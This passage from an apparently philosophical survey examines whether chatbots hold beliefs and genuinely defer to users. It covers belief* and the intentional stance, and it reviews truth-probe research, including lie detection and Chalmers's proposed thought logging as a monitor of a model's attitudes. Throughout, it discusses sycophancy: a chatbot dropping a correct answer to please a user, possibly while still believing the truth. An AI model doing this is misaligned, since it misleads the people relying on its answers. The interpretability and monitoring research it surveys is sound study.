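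Schwitzgebel also argues that when we ask what someone believes, we want to know how she will act, what she will feel and what she will infer. If we reserved "belief" for creatures with our architecture and called the alien's state "schmelief", we would soon want a third word for what the two have in common, and that word would be the useful one. Critics object that a scientific account should describe the underlying mechanisms. Schwitzgebel replies that this would give us a science of belief in humans or mammals, which cannot settle whether something built differently has beliefs.

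For machines that may not be conscious, he proposes a more modest notion, belief*, which involves only dispositions to behave and cognitive dispositions that one can ultimately spell out in terms of behaviour. A language model believes* that P if, roughly:

- it consistently says P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about P;
- it often says P, or things that fit with P, when P bears on another question;
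- it rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from P;
- it draws obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel found that leading models often fell short of this. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs to waffles, and sometimes refused to choose. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that it was cobalt. He thought such models probably had no beliefs* on these subjects, but were stable enough to have them about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Both models are now old, and newer models may well differ in which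 subjects they are stable on.

The fifth condition matters most for deference. A chatbot that abandons the answer "Canberra" when a user writes "I think it is B" either had no stable belief* to begin with or treated the remark as evidence. To tell which, one could replace the remark with one that is not evidence, such as "B is my favourite letter". If the chatbot switches just as often, its original answer was not stable enough to count as a belief*.

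Belief* is more demanding than Chalmers's generalized attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, because it requires a web of related answers and inferences. Theories of full belief differ on whether machines can have it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of these theories, including dispositionalism, allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. Language agents are programs built around a language model that store information and goals as ordinary sentences. An exception is psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by the detailed workings that psychology finds in people, and so may exclude machines that work differently.

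### Whether belief requires consciousness

Schwitzgebel's own account of full belief includes conscious experience. Someone who believes that P tends to feel surprise if P turns out false, to feel confident when asserting it, and to say it to herself in inner speech. We care about these experiences as well as her behaviour, so we would hesitate to call someone a believer if she said that P and acted on it while inwardly thinking it was false. Schwitzgebel therefore concludes that something with no experiences could be at best an in-between case of belief. He accepts that people's intuitions differ about "zombies", imaginary beings that behave just as we do but experience nothing.

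Someone who holds that belief requires experience can still accept that people keep their stored beliefs in dreamless sleep, because a sleeper is disposed to have the right experiences on waking. A machine that could never have experiences would lack that disposition.

If belief requires consciousness, we must show that a chatbot is conscious before we can show that it defers in the full sense. Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether chatbots are conscious, because every test relies on assumptions that supporters of rival theories reject. Asking the chatbot will not help much either. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that developers have trained some commercial models to firmly deny being conscious and left others freer to discuss it.

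The requirement makes less difference to research on deference than one might expect. One could define deference* as changing a belief* because of what a source thinks or says. This definition would leave out only what it feels like to be convinced. An experimenter could still test for deference* by varying the source's reliability or by checking what the system goes on to infer.

Schwitzgebel predicts that most people will drop the asterisk. He imagines a robot that helps a nurse and has always found a patient's pills in a certain drawer. Someone moves the pills while the robot is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved them. It would be natural to say that the robot thought the pills were there, and in time this may seem to be simply what "thought" means. That would be a change in the language, not a discovery that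 such robots had been conscious believers all along.

### How much a correct answer shows

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, set consciousness aside and argue that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours in other respects. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that most participants in the debate argue about one mental capacity at a time, and treats their broad defence as an exception. They begin with something any user can observe: if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. From there they reason roughly as follows:

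1. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it.
2. Anything that knows something also believes it.
3. Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and therefore goals.
4. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

They intend these steps as good evidence, not as definitions. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that he is the murderer, though he could conceivably be innocent. Similarly, thought experiments about mindless things that behave just like people, such as the octopus on the cable, show only that the evidence could mislead us.

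If this is right, the presupposition argument lets us infer that a system has attitudes from observing that it took someone's word for something. One of their observations is that ChatGPT, when a user corrects it about who wrote a book, acknowledges the mistake and updates its answer. But the dispute about "B" is over whether it took the user's word or only wrote what the user wanted.

Cappelen and Dever defend such observations by arguing that people are excellent at detecting minds, with a success rate well above 99 per cent. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object. Even ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned replies, fooled people only briefly, if at all. But nearly all the cases behind this success rate are easy, and a method that works on neighbours and refrigerators may do much worse on a machine that learned from human writing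 to sound like a person. Cappelen and Dever consider the related worry that we detect people rather than minds, and reply that we also attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. Our willingness to do so does not show that we would be right.

Someone could also accept that the chatbot answers questions but deny that it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever think this leaves unexplained why it keeps answering correctly. But an encyclopedia is also consistently right, and we explain this by what the people who wrote it knew.

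Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares a person, Bob, with a simple chatbot, BOT. Asked which country is to the south of Rwanda, both answer Burundi. Bob can also look at a map, ask someone else or debate the answer, but BOT cannot. Shanahan holds that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in response to evidence from the world. Grace Helton makes a related argument about whether one can believe what one cannot revise. Shanahan thinks it is a mistake even to ask what the language model inside BOT believes, because it only predicts words. In Shanahan's view, predicting "Burundi" after a question about Rwanda is no more geographical knowledge than predicting "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle".

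The nursery rhyme is a poor comparison if the model predicts "Burundi" by keeping track of where countries are, since completing "Twinkle, twinkle" requires nothing like that. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that the earlier paper was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", not about what language models ultimately are. The word fits best when someone goes to check whether a pot is full of water and reports back. It needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, the ability to retrieve web pages and run code, and finally a body. So there is a stronger case for ascribing beliefs to a chatbot that can look up the capital after reading "I think it is B" than to BOT.

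Goldstein and Levinstein see no barrier to beliefs in a human whose whole life consists of reading and writing text, which suggests that having beliefs does not require going to look at things such as pots. But such a person could still check one message against another. Some ability to check matters for deference in particular, because a system without it would depend entirely on what its training had taught it about which sources are reliable.

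A more sweeping objection is that we never need to mention beliefs to explain what a computer does. In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Yunlong Cao argues that experts could in principle verify any program by inspecting its steps, so the algorithm is the best explanation of the output and nothing supports an inference to mental states. But an explanation that is available in principle may not be the best one for every purpose, as Dennett observed about chess programs. A list of billions of multiplications would not explain to a user why a chatbot names Canberra whether she asks about Australia's capital, its embassies or its parliament. A belief that Canberra is the capital would explain all three answers.

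### What a chatbot could want

Frankish applies the intentional stance to ChatGPT 3.5 and finds many beliefs but only one basic desire. He asked it where the novelist Balzac was married, whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and which town a fan called Sally should visit to see where he was married. The answers all fitted a wedding in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish thinks one could have predicted them only by crediting the model with the belief that Balzac was married there. On another trial the answer was Paris, and Frankish acknowledges that models sometimes invent facts or contradict themselves. Still, he considers the intentional stance the only practical way to deal with them.

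When we take the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform, warn and comfort one another because they are social creatures who depend on cooperation. A language model does not have to feed itself, reproduce or get along with anyone, so Frankish sees no reason to think that it wants to tell us anything. He compares it to a chess program, whose moves make sense if we credit it with a desire to play chess. Similarly, he credits a language model with a desire to play "the chat game", whose aim is to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

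Frankish argues that saying the model wants to predict the next word would be no practical help, because to predict its replies on that basis, we would have to attribute to it enormously detailed beliefs about sequences of words.

If Frankish is right, one of the two unknowns is fixed, and a changed answer must come from a changed belief. But that belief could be about the capital or about which reply is now a good move in the game. A player who thinks it uncooperative to contradict people might answer "B" while still believing the capital is Canberra. Frankish also allows that the model's beliefs may be about sentences rather than the world, for example that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good sentence to use. He suspects that the two descriptions predict the same replies. The difference still matters for deference, since someone can come to regard a sentence as a good move because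 the user likes it, without coming to think it is true.

Frankish's case for attributing only a single desire to the model also depends on the model only chatting. He explains that we attribute richer desires to people because their talk is part of a large web of other behaviour. A model that edits files, spends money or books flights has the beginnings of such a web.

### When a change of wording changes the answer

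A chatbot may change its answer to a question when someone rephrases it slightly. This is a problem for anyone who identifies beliefs with patterns in behaviour, because there may be no pattern to find. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

Cappelen and Dever warn against the performance–existence fallacy, which is to infer from a system's poor performance that it has no mind. Children make things up, wander off in the middle of a conversation and refuse to defend what they have said, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. This is a fair reply to someone who denies that chatbots have minds because they make mistakes, but it gives less support to the claim that a chatbot has a particular belief. A child who says "Sydney" or "Canberra" depending on how one asks has a mind, but has no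 settled belief about the capital of Australia. To show that a chatbot changed its view of the capital, one has to show that it had a view on that particular question, not just that it has beliefs.

Recent evidence suggests stability depends on the topic. Schwitzgebel found stability on Paris but not on waffles. In Huang and Zhang's 2026 experiment with moral stories, the models gave the same verdict all 21 times on some stories and split on others. However, repeating a question verbatim is an easier test than rewording it, so a model could pass the first and fail the second.

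*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) examines whether models hold some commitments more firmly than others. A core belief is one that many other beliefs and inferences depend on, so people tend to protect it, if necessary by motivated reasoning. To test whether models would keep their supposed core commitments, the experimenters put them under sustained pressure and general scepticism but gave them no specific evidence against the claims. They did not assume that these commitments were beliefs in the full sense. The important comparison is between these commitments and ones a model has picked up during the conversation. If a model's answers are merely unstable, we would expect it to abandon both kinds about equally often, but if it has an organised body of beliefs, we would expect it to abandon the recent and isolated ones first.

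One reply to the objection is that each conversation has its own believer. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model that writes poetry for a user one day and plays chess the next. The chess player has no interest in poems, but its moves still make sense in terms of its own beliefs and goals. If so, answers should agree within a conversation even if they differ between conversations. Frankish's questions about Balzac test this on a small scale.

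The reply has an odd consequence, because chatbots pick their words partly at random. Suppose that 100 people start new conversations with the same question, that the model answers without writing out any reasoning, and that 70 people get "A" (Canberra) and 30 get "B" (Sydney). The reply seems to imply that the model believes Canberra is the capital in 70 conversations and Sydney in the other 30. But until the program picked the letter, all 100 conversations had the same context and essentially the same activations, so the different answers cannot have expressed different beliefs. At most, a conversation acquires its belief by giving the answer and then sticking to it. One could test this by continuing the 30 conversations. If the model goes on to place the embassies in Sydney, it has at least a short-lived disposition to treat Sydney as the capital, but if it places them in Canberra, "B"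 was only a slip.

Another reply is that a stable goal explains the varied answers. Perhaps the model always wants to please the user, and says different things because different users want to hear different things. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the variation would then be evidence that the model is lying, not that it lacks beliefs. If the model does have this goal, its answers should change with signs of what the user wants and otherwise stay the same.

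The studies of sycophancy fit this prediction, but other evidence does not. In the multiple-choice experiment from 2026, the researchers had to guard against answers that were correct only because a model favoured a certain letter, and no user is pleased by the letter itself. Nor would anyone have been pleased that Claude 3.7 Sonnet named iron and then cobalt in a single reply. A desire to please can therefore explain only part of the instability. This explanation also requires the model to have a belief that stays the same while its answers vary, since a liar must have a view of the truth. One could look for that belief inside the model, or in tasks where only the truth will please the user.

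The model's beliefs may also be fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. Similarly, someone may be unable to recite an old telephone number but still dial it without hesitation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, mention this possibility and also that models may accept propositions without believing them. They argue that telling such states apart requires observing a model in many settings and varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately. If a chatbot's answer changes with the stakes while the evidence stays the same, that suggests acceptance.

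### Who the believer would be

When a user says of a chatbot that "it changed its mind", "it" could refer to any of three things that Frankish distinguishes in a note: the model as an abstract type, a physical copy running on a server, or the brief activity of that copy in one chat. He sets aside the abstract type because abstract things do not cause anything, and for his purposes treats the physical copy as the believer.

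If the believer is the model with its trained weights, users cannot change its beliefs by talking to it, because only further training changes the weights. The same is true of a physical copy, which has the same weights. A copy may also serve many users at once, and answer "Canberra" to one who asks for Australia's capital and "Sydney" to another. Ascribing contradictory beliefs to it would not help anyone predict its next answer.

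A single conversation is a better candidate. Its context grows as the user and the chatbot write, and the chatbot's later replies depend on that context. The chatbot can switch from treating Canberra as Australia's capital to treating Sydney as the capital, and continue to do so for the rest of the conversation. "It changed its mind" could then be true, but only of that conversation, which began with the user's first message. The next user who asks will probably still be told "Canberra".

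The believer might also be a character that the model portrays. Shanahan says we can use human terms for language models fairly freely if we frame what they do as role play. A novelist can write that her detective changed his mind about the butler without changing her own mind. Likewise, the helpful assistant might defer to the user about Sydney while whatever produces the assistant's lines does not.

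The comparison works best when a user has asked for a role, such as a confused tourist who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It applies less clearly to the chatbot's ordinary manner. A novelist has opinions of her own when she stops writing, but a base model, which will continue almost any text in almost any voice, has no obvious equivalent. The assistant's supposed beliefs can also have real effects, such as a passenger landing in Sydney because the assistant booked a flight there. An interpretationist who predicts the booking from the assistant's belief has little reason to call the belief fictional, even if "the assistant" is a role that the model learned in training.

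### Agents, memory and borrowed goals

Language models began to show something like planning even in simple games. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study in which Mei and colleagues had models play the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals. ChatGPT-4's proposals did not change, but after playing the proposer it tended to ask for less as the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take these results to suggest that the models can reason about other players. The results could also count as instability, since earlier text in the context changed how the models played.

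Agents that write software provide stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails, and they often write out a plan and follow it. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a certain function contains the error and that it wants the tests to pass. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) holds that there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, and that the question is largely empirical. The long series of actions also makes interpretation easier, because an observer can compare what an agent says with what it does, for example if it says the error is in one file but keeps editing another.

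Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless leave the question open, partly because the agents they describe start every session afresh, with no lasting body of beliefs that could grow from one session to the next. Memory changes this. Suppose that after a conversation an agent writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" in its notes, and a week later it reads the note and books a flight to Sydney. Its weights have not changed, but it now has a disposition that has outlived the conversation, and the believer would be the whole system, including the notes. If the agent had instead written "The user thinks that the capital is Sydney", it would have remembered the user's opinion without adopting it.

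Their other doubts concern desires. The user's instructions set the agent's goals, so its desires seem to be borrowed from the user. Its behaviour also reflects pretraining, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them. Its apparent goals may therefore be a mix of competing tendencies.

Employees also work towards goals that other people set, though they usually have their own reasons for doing so, such as pay. An agent may have no such reasons, which weakens the case that it wants anything for itself. But a goal set by someone else can make it easier to find out what the agent believes. The woman with the umbrella was hard to interpret because we did not know how much she minded getting wet. If an agent reliably pursues the tasks it is given, and a user tells it to book a diplomat into a hotel near the embassies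 in Australia's capital, we know what it is trying to do, so the city it chooses is good evidence of which city it believes is the capital.

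## Identifying beliefs by their role inside the system

Representationalists accept behaviour as evidence of belief but do not think belief consists in behaviour. On their view, a chatbot believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia only if it has an inner state with that content and that state plays the role of a belief. The chatbot must treat the content as true, drawing conclusions from it and relying on it when choosing what to write or do.

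The same content can also play roles other than belief. Suppose researchers decode "Sydney is the capital of Australia" from a chatbot's activations during a conversation. The chatbot may believe it. But if the user is writing a novel in which the government has moved, the chatbot may only be supposing it. If the user is campaigning to move the government, the chatbot may have adopted it as a goal. And if the user has just written "I think it's Sydney", the chatbot may represent only that the *user* thinks so. These states differ in how they affect the chatbot's later behaviour. If the user asked where to post a real letter to parliament, a chatbot with the belief would name Sydney, while a chatbot with any of the other states should name Canberra.

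Language models seem to represent other parties' views. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested two small open models on short stories in which a character may be mistaken about something. By probing the models' activations, the experimenters could determine whether a statement was true in the story and whether the character believed it. So a probe that detects a proposition about Sydney just after the user's remark may be detecting the user's view rather than the chatbot's.

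### Four criteria for a belief-like state

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that an inner state should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. They look inside because the usual position is reversed for language models. With people, we have plenty of behaviour and little access to the brain, but researchers can read and alter every activation of an open model, while in 2024 most models did little except write text. Agents now supply far more behaviour, but the access is still an advantage. The criteria, with a test for each, are as follows:

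- Accuracy: what one reads off the state should mostly be right about settled facts that the model ought to know. The test is to decode it for a mixed list of true and false statements and count the errors.
- Coherence: the verdicts on related statements should fit together. The test is to compare "Paris is in France" with "Paris is not in France", or "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup".
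- Uniformity: one way of reading the state should work for different subjects. The test is to develop the method on statements about cities, say, and try it on statements about numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, to determine what it writes. The test is to alter the state and see whether the output changes to match.

To illustrate the use criterion, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. Researchers alter the model's activations so that "75 is bigger than 50" registers as false. If the model then recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, that is evidence that it was using the altered state.

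All four criteria come in degrees, and some bear more closely on belief than others. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that makes the state useful to investigators. They grant that a model might track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, and would still have beliefs in some sense. Failing on uniformity therefore seems less damaging than failing on use. A state that met the other three criteria but was never used would be accurate without affecting what the model does.

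Use is also the hardest to test, because what a belief leads a system to do depends on the system's goals. Accurate beliefs help a model whether it is trying to tell the truth or to lie. If researchers made a model represent "Paris is in France" as false, the model should start denying the sentence if it is honest, but asserting it if it is trying to lie.

### How truth probes work

Most attempts to find such a state use truth probes, which read off from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early one in 2023. The method has four steps:

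1. The researchers collect true and false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. They run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token, where information from the whole statement has come together.
3. They train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the statement was true. The classifier never receives the statement itself.
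4. They try the classifier on new statements.

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network, but many later researchers have used something simpler:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights set in training, and w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1. A statement with activations 1.5 and 1 would score 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. A statement with activations 0.5 and 2 would score 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. The further a statement's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

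This method is supervised, which means that someone has to label the statements true or false beforehand. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed an unsupervised alternative in 2022, contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and looks for a probe whose probabilities behave as coherent credences should:

P(p) + P(not-p) = 1

A probe that answered 0.5 every time would satisfy this and be useless. The training therefore also penalises indecision. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the penalty for each pair as

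(1 − P(p) − P(not-p))² + (the smaller of P(p) and P(not-p))²

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. A pair at 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.25, and an incoherent pair at 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. Swapping the two probabilities in every pair leaves the total unchanged, so a probe that classified every true statement as false would do just as well, and someone still has to decide which end of the direction means "true".

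### Statements that contain "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that both methods fail on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell's data included "Penguins can fly" but nothing like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann negated a set of common facts, the accuracy of these probes dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method, even when the probes had been trained on other negated statements. Some probes did worse than guessing, which gets about half the answers right.

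A score below chance is a clue to what a probe has learned. A probe that registers only whether "penguins" and "fly" go together will do well on plain statements but label their true negations false and their false negations true.

Better data would remove this confusion, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect others. Researchers can use only statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and nearly all of these are also easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe for any of those properties would look accurate. Requiring coherence doesn't solve the problem, because most people also usually believe exactly one of a statement and its negation. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that for any probe found by contrast-consistent search and any feature, there is a probe for that feature with the same penalty.

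Lennart Bürger and colleagues largely solved the problem with "not" in 2024. They found one direction that tracks truth whether or not a statement is negated, and another that tracks truth but reverses for negated statements. In *Truth is universal*, they report that a probe built on this finding identified lies in realistic scenarios with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary supervised probe and 73 per cent for contrast-consistent search.

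### How newer results score on accuracy and coherence

Recent studies usually score a probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

On simple facts, truth probes now meet the accuracy criterion easily. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) probed Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and got a score of 1.0 on statements about animals. When they gave the same network random weights, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. This drop answers the worry that a probe might learn the facts itself from the labelled examples.

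Probes are less accurate when a model has to work out the answer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested four open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and a probe trained on that task scored 0.82. True and false statements became hard to separate when they involved sums with two or three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8). But Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so some of the low scores may come from models that could not do the sums. If a model has no belief about such a sum, that is not evidence that it lacks beliefs about simpler matters, such as where Paris is.

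The coherence results suggest that the early failures were partly due to weak models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negations, across six topics and eight Llama models. The probes beat chance on no topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B, and all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the most capable model. For the stronger models, the choice among four kinds of probe hardly mattered. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the inconsistency that Levinstein and Herrmann found to the models rather than the probes. Their standard of success was lenient, since any score above 0.5 counted.

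Poulis and colleagues add that a probe's accuracy can depend on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar statements but scored about 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe got both right. The model seems to represent first that Paris and Australia don't go together, and only later that the negated statement is true. If so, the early state could be an input to a judgement, and the later one would be the better candidate for a belief.

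Coherence also requires that irrelevant text not change a probe's verdict. Schouten and colleagues placed various sentences before a statement and measured how much the probability the probe assigned to the statement changed. For probes trained on statements without context, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often changed the probability about as much as a relevant premise did. Training the probes with premises present reduced the problem but did not remove it. The language models tested were older ones, with 7 and 13 billion weights.

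### Whether one state is both uniform and used

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. These probes failed almost completely on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user, scoring about 0.55, but a single probe trained on all the data together did well throughout. Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions of every degree of generality coexist, which is why earlier studies could find both a shared direction and separate ones.

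Poulis and colleagues found that, in their smaller models, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists had shown that the information was there. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the direction that probes found, and for simple facts the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. A probe trained on statements presented without that question may therefore miss the state the model is in when it is asked whether they are correct.

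Ying and colleagues' fictional statements raise a problem for the belief interpretation. If a direction puts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" on the same side as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", it cannot simply mark what the model takes to be true of the world, unless the model believes Frodo was real. It might mark what is correct to say on the subject at hand. This does not rule out belief, because people also call the Frodo sentence true, meaning true in the story. Still, we would expect fact and fiction to share a direction if the underlying state covered suppositions as well. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) developed a relevant measure in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They train a probe to separate true from not-true statements, change the definition of "true", and measure how far the probe's boundary moves.

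To test use, Ying and colleagues added each truth direction in turn to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much probability the model gave the correct answer relative to a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, and the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. Most of the specific directions therefore passed the test of use, but the general direction, which was the most uniform, failed it. The direction specific to sycophantic answers also failed, and lowered the ratio even more than the general one did. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. But they also point out that the questions were all factual, which favoured the specific directions. The effects were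 also small, and mostly changed the model's confidence without changing its answer.

Schouten and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to a belief's role in inference. They altered how Llama 2 13B represented a premise, such as that December is a winter month in New York, so that it registered as less true. They then checked a conclusion that depended on it, such as an answer to when New York has its shortest days. Conclusions that the premise supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and conclusions that it contradicted became more probable. This should happen if the state works as a premise in the model's reasoning. However, they read the conclusion's probability from the same truth direction, so the experiment shows that one such state affects another but doesn't show that either affects what the model writes.

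Two studies of a much simpler case give reason not to infer from a successful probe that a network uses the information the probe reads. Both concern hidden Markov models, processes that move between unobserved states and emit a symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a network has to track the probability of each hidden state. Researchers can calculate these probabilities exactly, so they know what the network should predict after an intervention, which nobody knows for a belief about Paris. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe could read the probabilities accurately from a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, but that intervening on them failed entirely. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces part of the problem to probes trained without regularisation, a penalty that keeps their weights small. These probes tend to pick out features that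 do not behave as they should under intervention.

All these results come from open models with at most 70 billion weights. Given the trend that Bao and colleagues found, it is reasonable to expect today's leading models to be more coherent. It is harder to guess whether they also make more use of a general truth direction.

### A state that changes with the part being played

An actor playing the king of Denmark draws conclusions from the claim that he is king, but he does not believe it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a truth direction that seems to track what is true for the role a model is playing rather than what the model itself believes. They trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions paired with both right and wrong answers. They included conversations in which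 a user had declared it "opposite day" and asked for false answers, so that the probe would not just learn which answer the model was supposed to give.

They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which it had made strange claims about chakras and ended by calling itself a god. On general factual questions, its accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. On questions about chakras, it fell from 78 per cent to zero, and the probe's classifications reversed, so that false answers were labelled factual. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories that the model had seemingly written at a user's request had little effect.

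Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role play, not to a change in what the model believes. The argument between the two copies supports this, because a person who argues both sides of a debate does not change her mind with each speech. But the probe might have missed some other state that stayed constant throughout. They also took their readings after the answer, so they could not show that the state they measured had helped to produce it. Their separate interventions before the answer sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

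An older hypothesis that would explain such a direction comes from *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), which proposes that models infer whether a text comes from a truthful or untruthful kind of speaker and continue it accordingly. As evidence, it reports that training a model to answer truthfully on some subjects made it more truthful on others. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as agreement with the majority of their training examples, and notes that models' outputs sometimes disagree with this encoded "truth". On either account, a truth probe might detect what a certain kind of writer would say at that point in the text.

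The four criteria do not by themselves separate playing a role from believing, because a role can be coherent and the model certainly uses it. A belief differs from a supposition in that it guides someone beyond a particular story or argument, whereas a supposition guides her only within the one it belongs to. Researchers would therefore learn more from an intervention if they checked its effects on several unrelated tasks instead of a single answer.

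### A running log of a system's attitudes

Truth probes are one part of a project that Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, which is to explain what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. He sets a concrete goal for it, which he calls thought logging. A second system would monitor the first and keep a running list of its attitudes. His own sample log is about a game of chess, but two invented logs for the chatbot that switches to B show why such a list would help:

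| If the chatbot changed its view | If it only gave way |
|---|---|
| Judge (credence 0.95): The user thinks that Sydney is the capital. | Judge (credence 0.95): The user thinks that Sydney is the capital. |
| Judge (credence 0.65): Sydney is the capital. | Judge (credence 0.1): Sydney is the capital. |
| Goal: I give the correct answer. | Goal: I please the user. |
| Action: I answer "B". | Action: I answer "B". |

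Chalmers also imagines reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that produced it. A link in the left-hand log from the user's opinion to the new credence would be direct evidence for the fourth condition of deference, that the stance changed because of what the source thinks.

A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible because the list could be endless. Someone who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital arguably also believes that either Canberra is Australia's capital or the moon is made of cheese, along with countless similar claims. Chalmers suggests listing only active judgements, or letting investigators search for the attitudes that interest them.

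No existing method comes close to producing a full log. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and sometimes includes goals, but it is often wrong about why the model gave its answer. Techniques for editing stored facts work on one chosen fact at a time. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-describe a model's activations as a small number of active features, can reveal features that researchers weren't looking for. One that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million possible features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But these features mostly correspond to concepts, and a list of active concepts doesn't show how they are related. For example, "Canberra", "Sydney", "capital" and "user" would be active in both of the cases logged above.

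Feng, Russell and Steinhardt addressed this in 2024 with what they called propositional probes. Suppose that a model reads a text which implies that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru. As Chalmers describes it, the method has these steps:

1. A name probe picks out the people, Greg and Maria.
2. A country probe picks out Italy and Peru.
3. A binding probe works out which name goes with which country. It relies on an earlier finding that when a model connects two things, their activations share values in a particular part of the activation space.
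4. The results are combined into propositions, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

Ordinary probes would need separate training for each of the 5,000 propositions that combine one of 100 names with one of 50 countries, whereas this method builds them all from the same few parts. Chalmers finds the method suggestive but far from open-ended, because someone has to choose the categories beforehand.

The method also recovers only the proposition, not the model's attitude to it. LivesIn(Greg, Italy) would presumably appear whether the model took the text to be true, treated it as fiction, or was tracking what a gossip had said. Chalmers similarly objects that probes in general suit states like belief but do not extend in any obvious way to goals. To tell the two logs in the table apart, one would need a way to recover the words "judge" and "goal" as well as what follows them.

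### Whether generalized attitudes are enough

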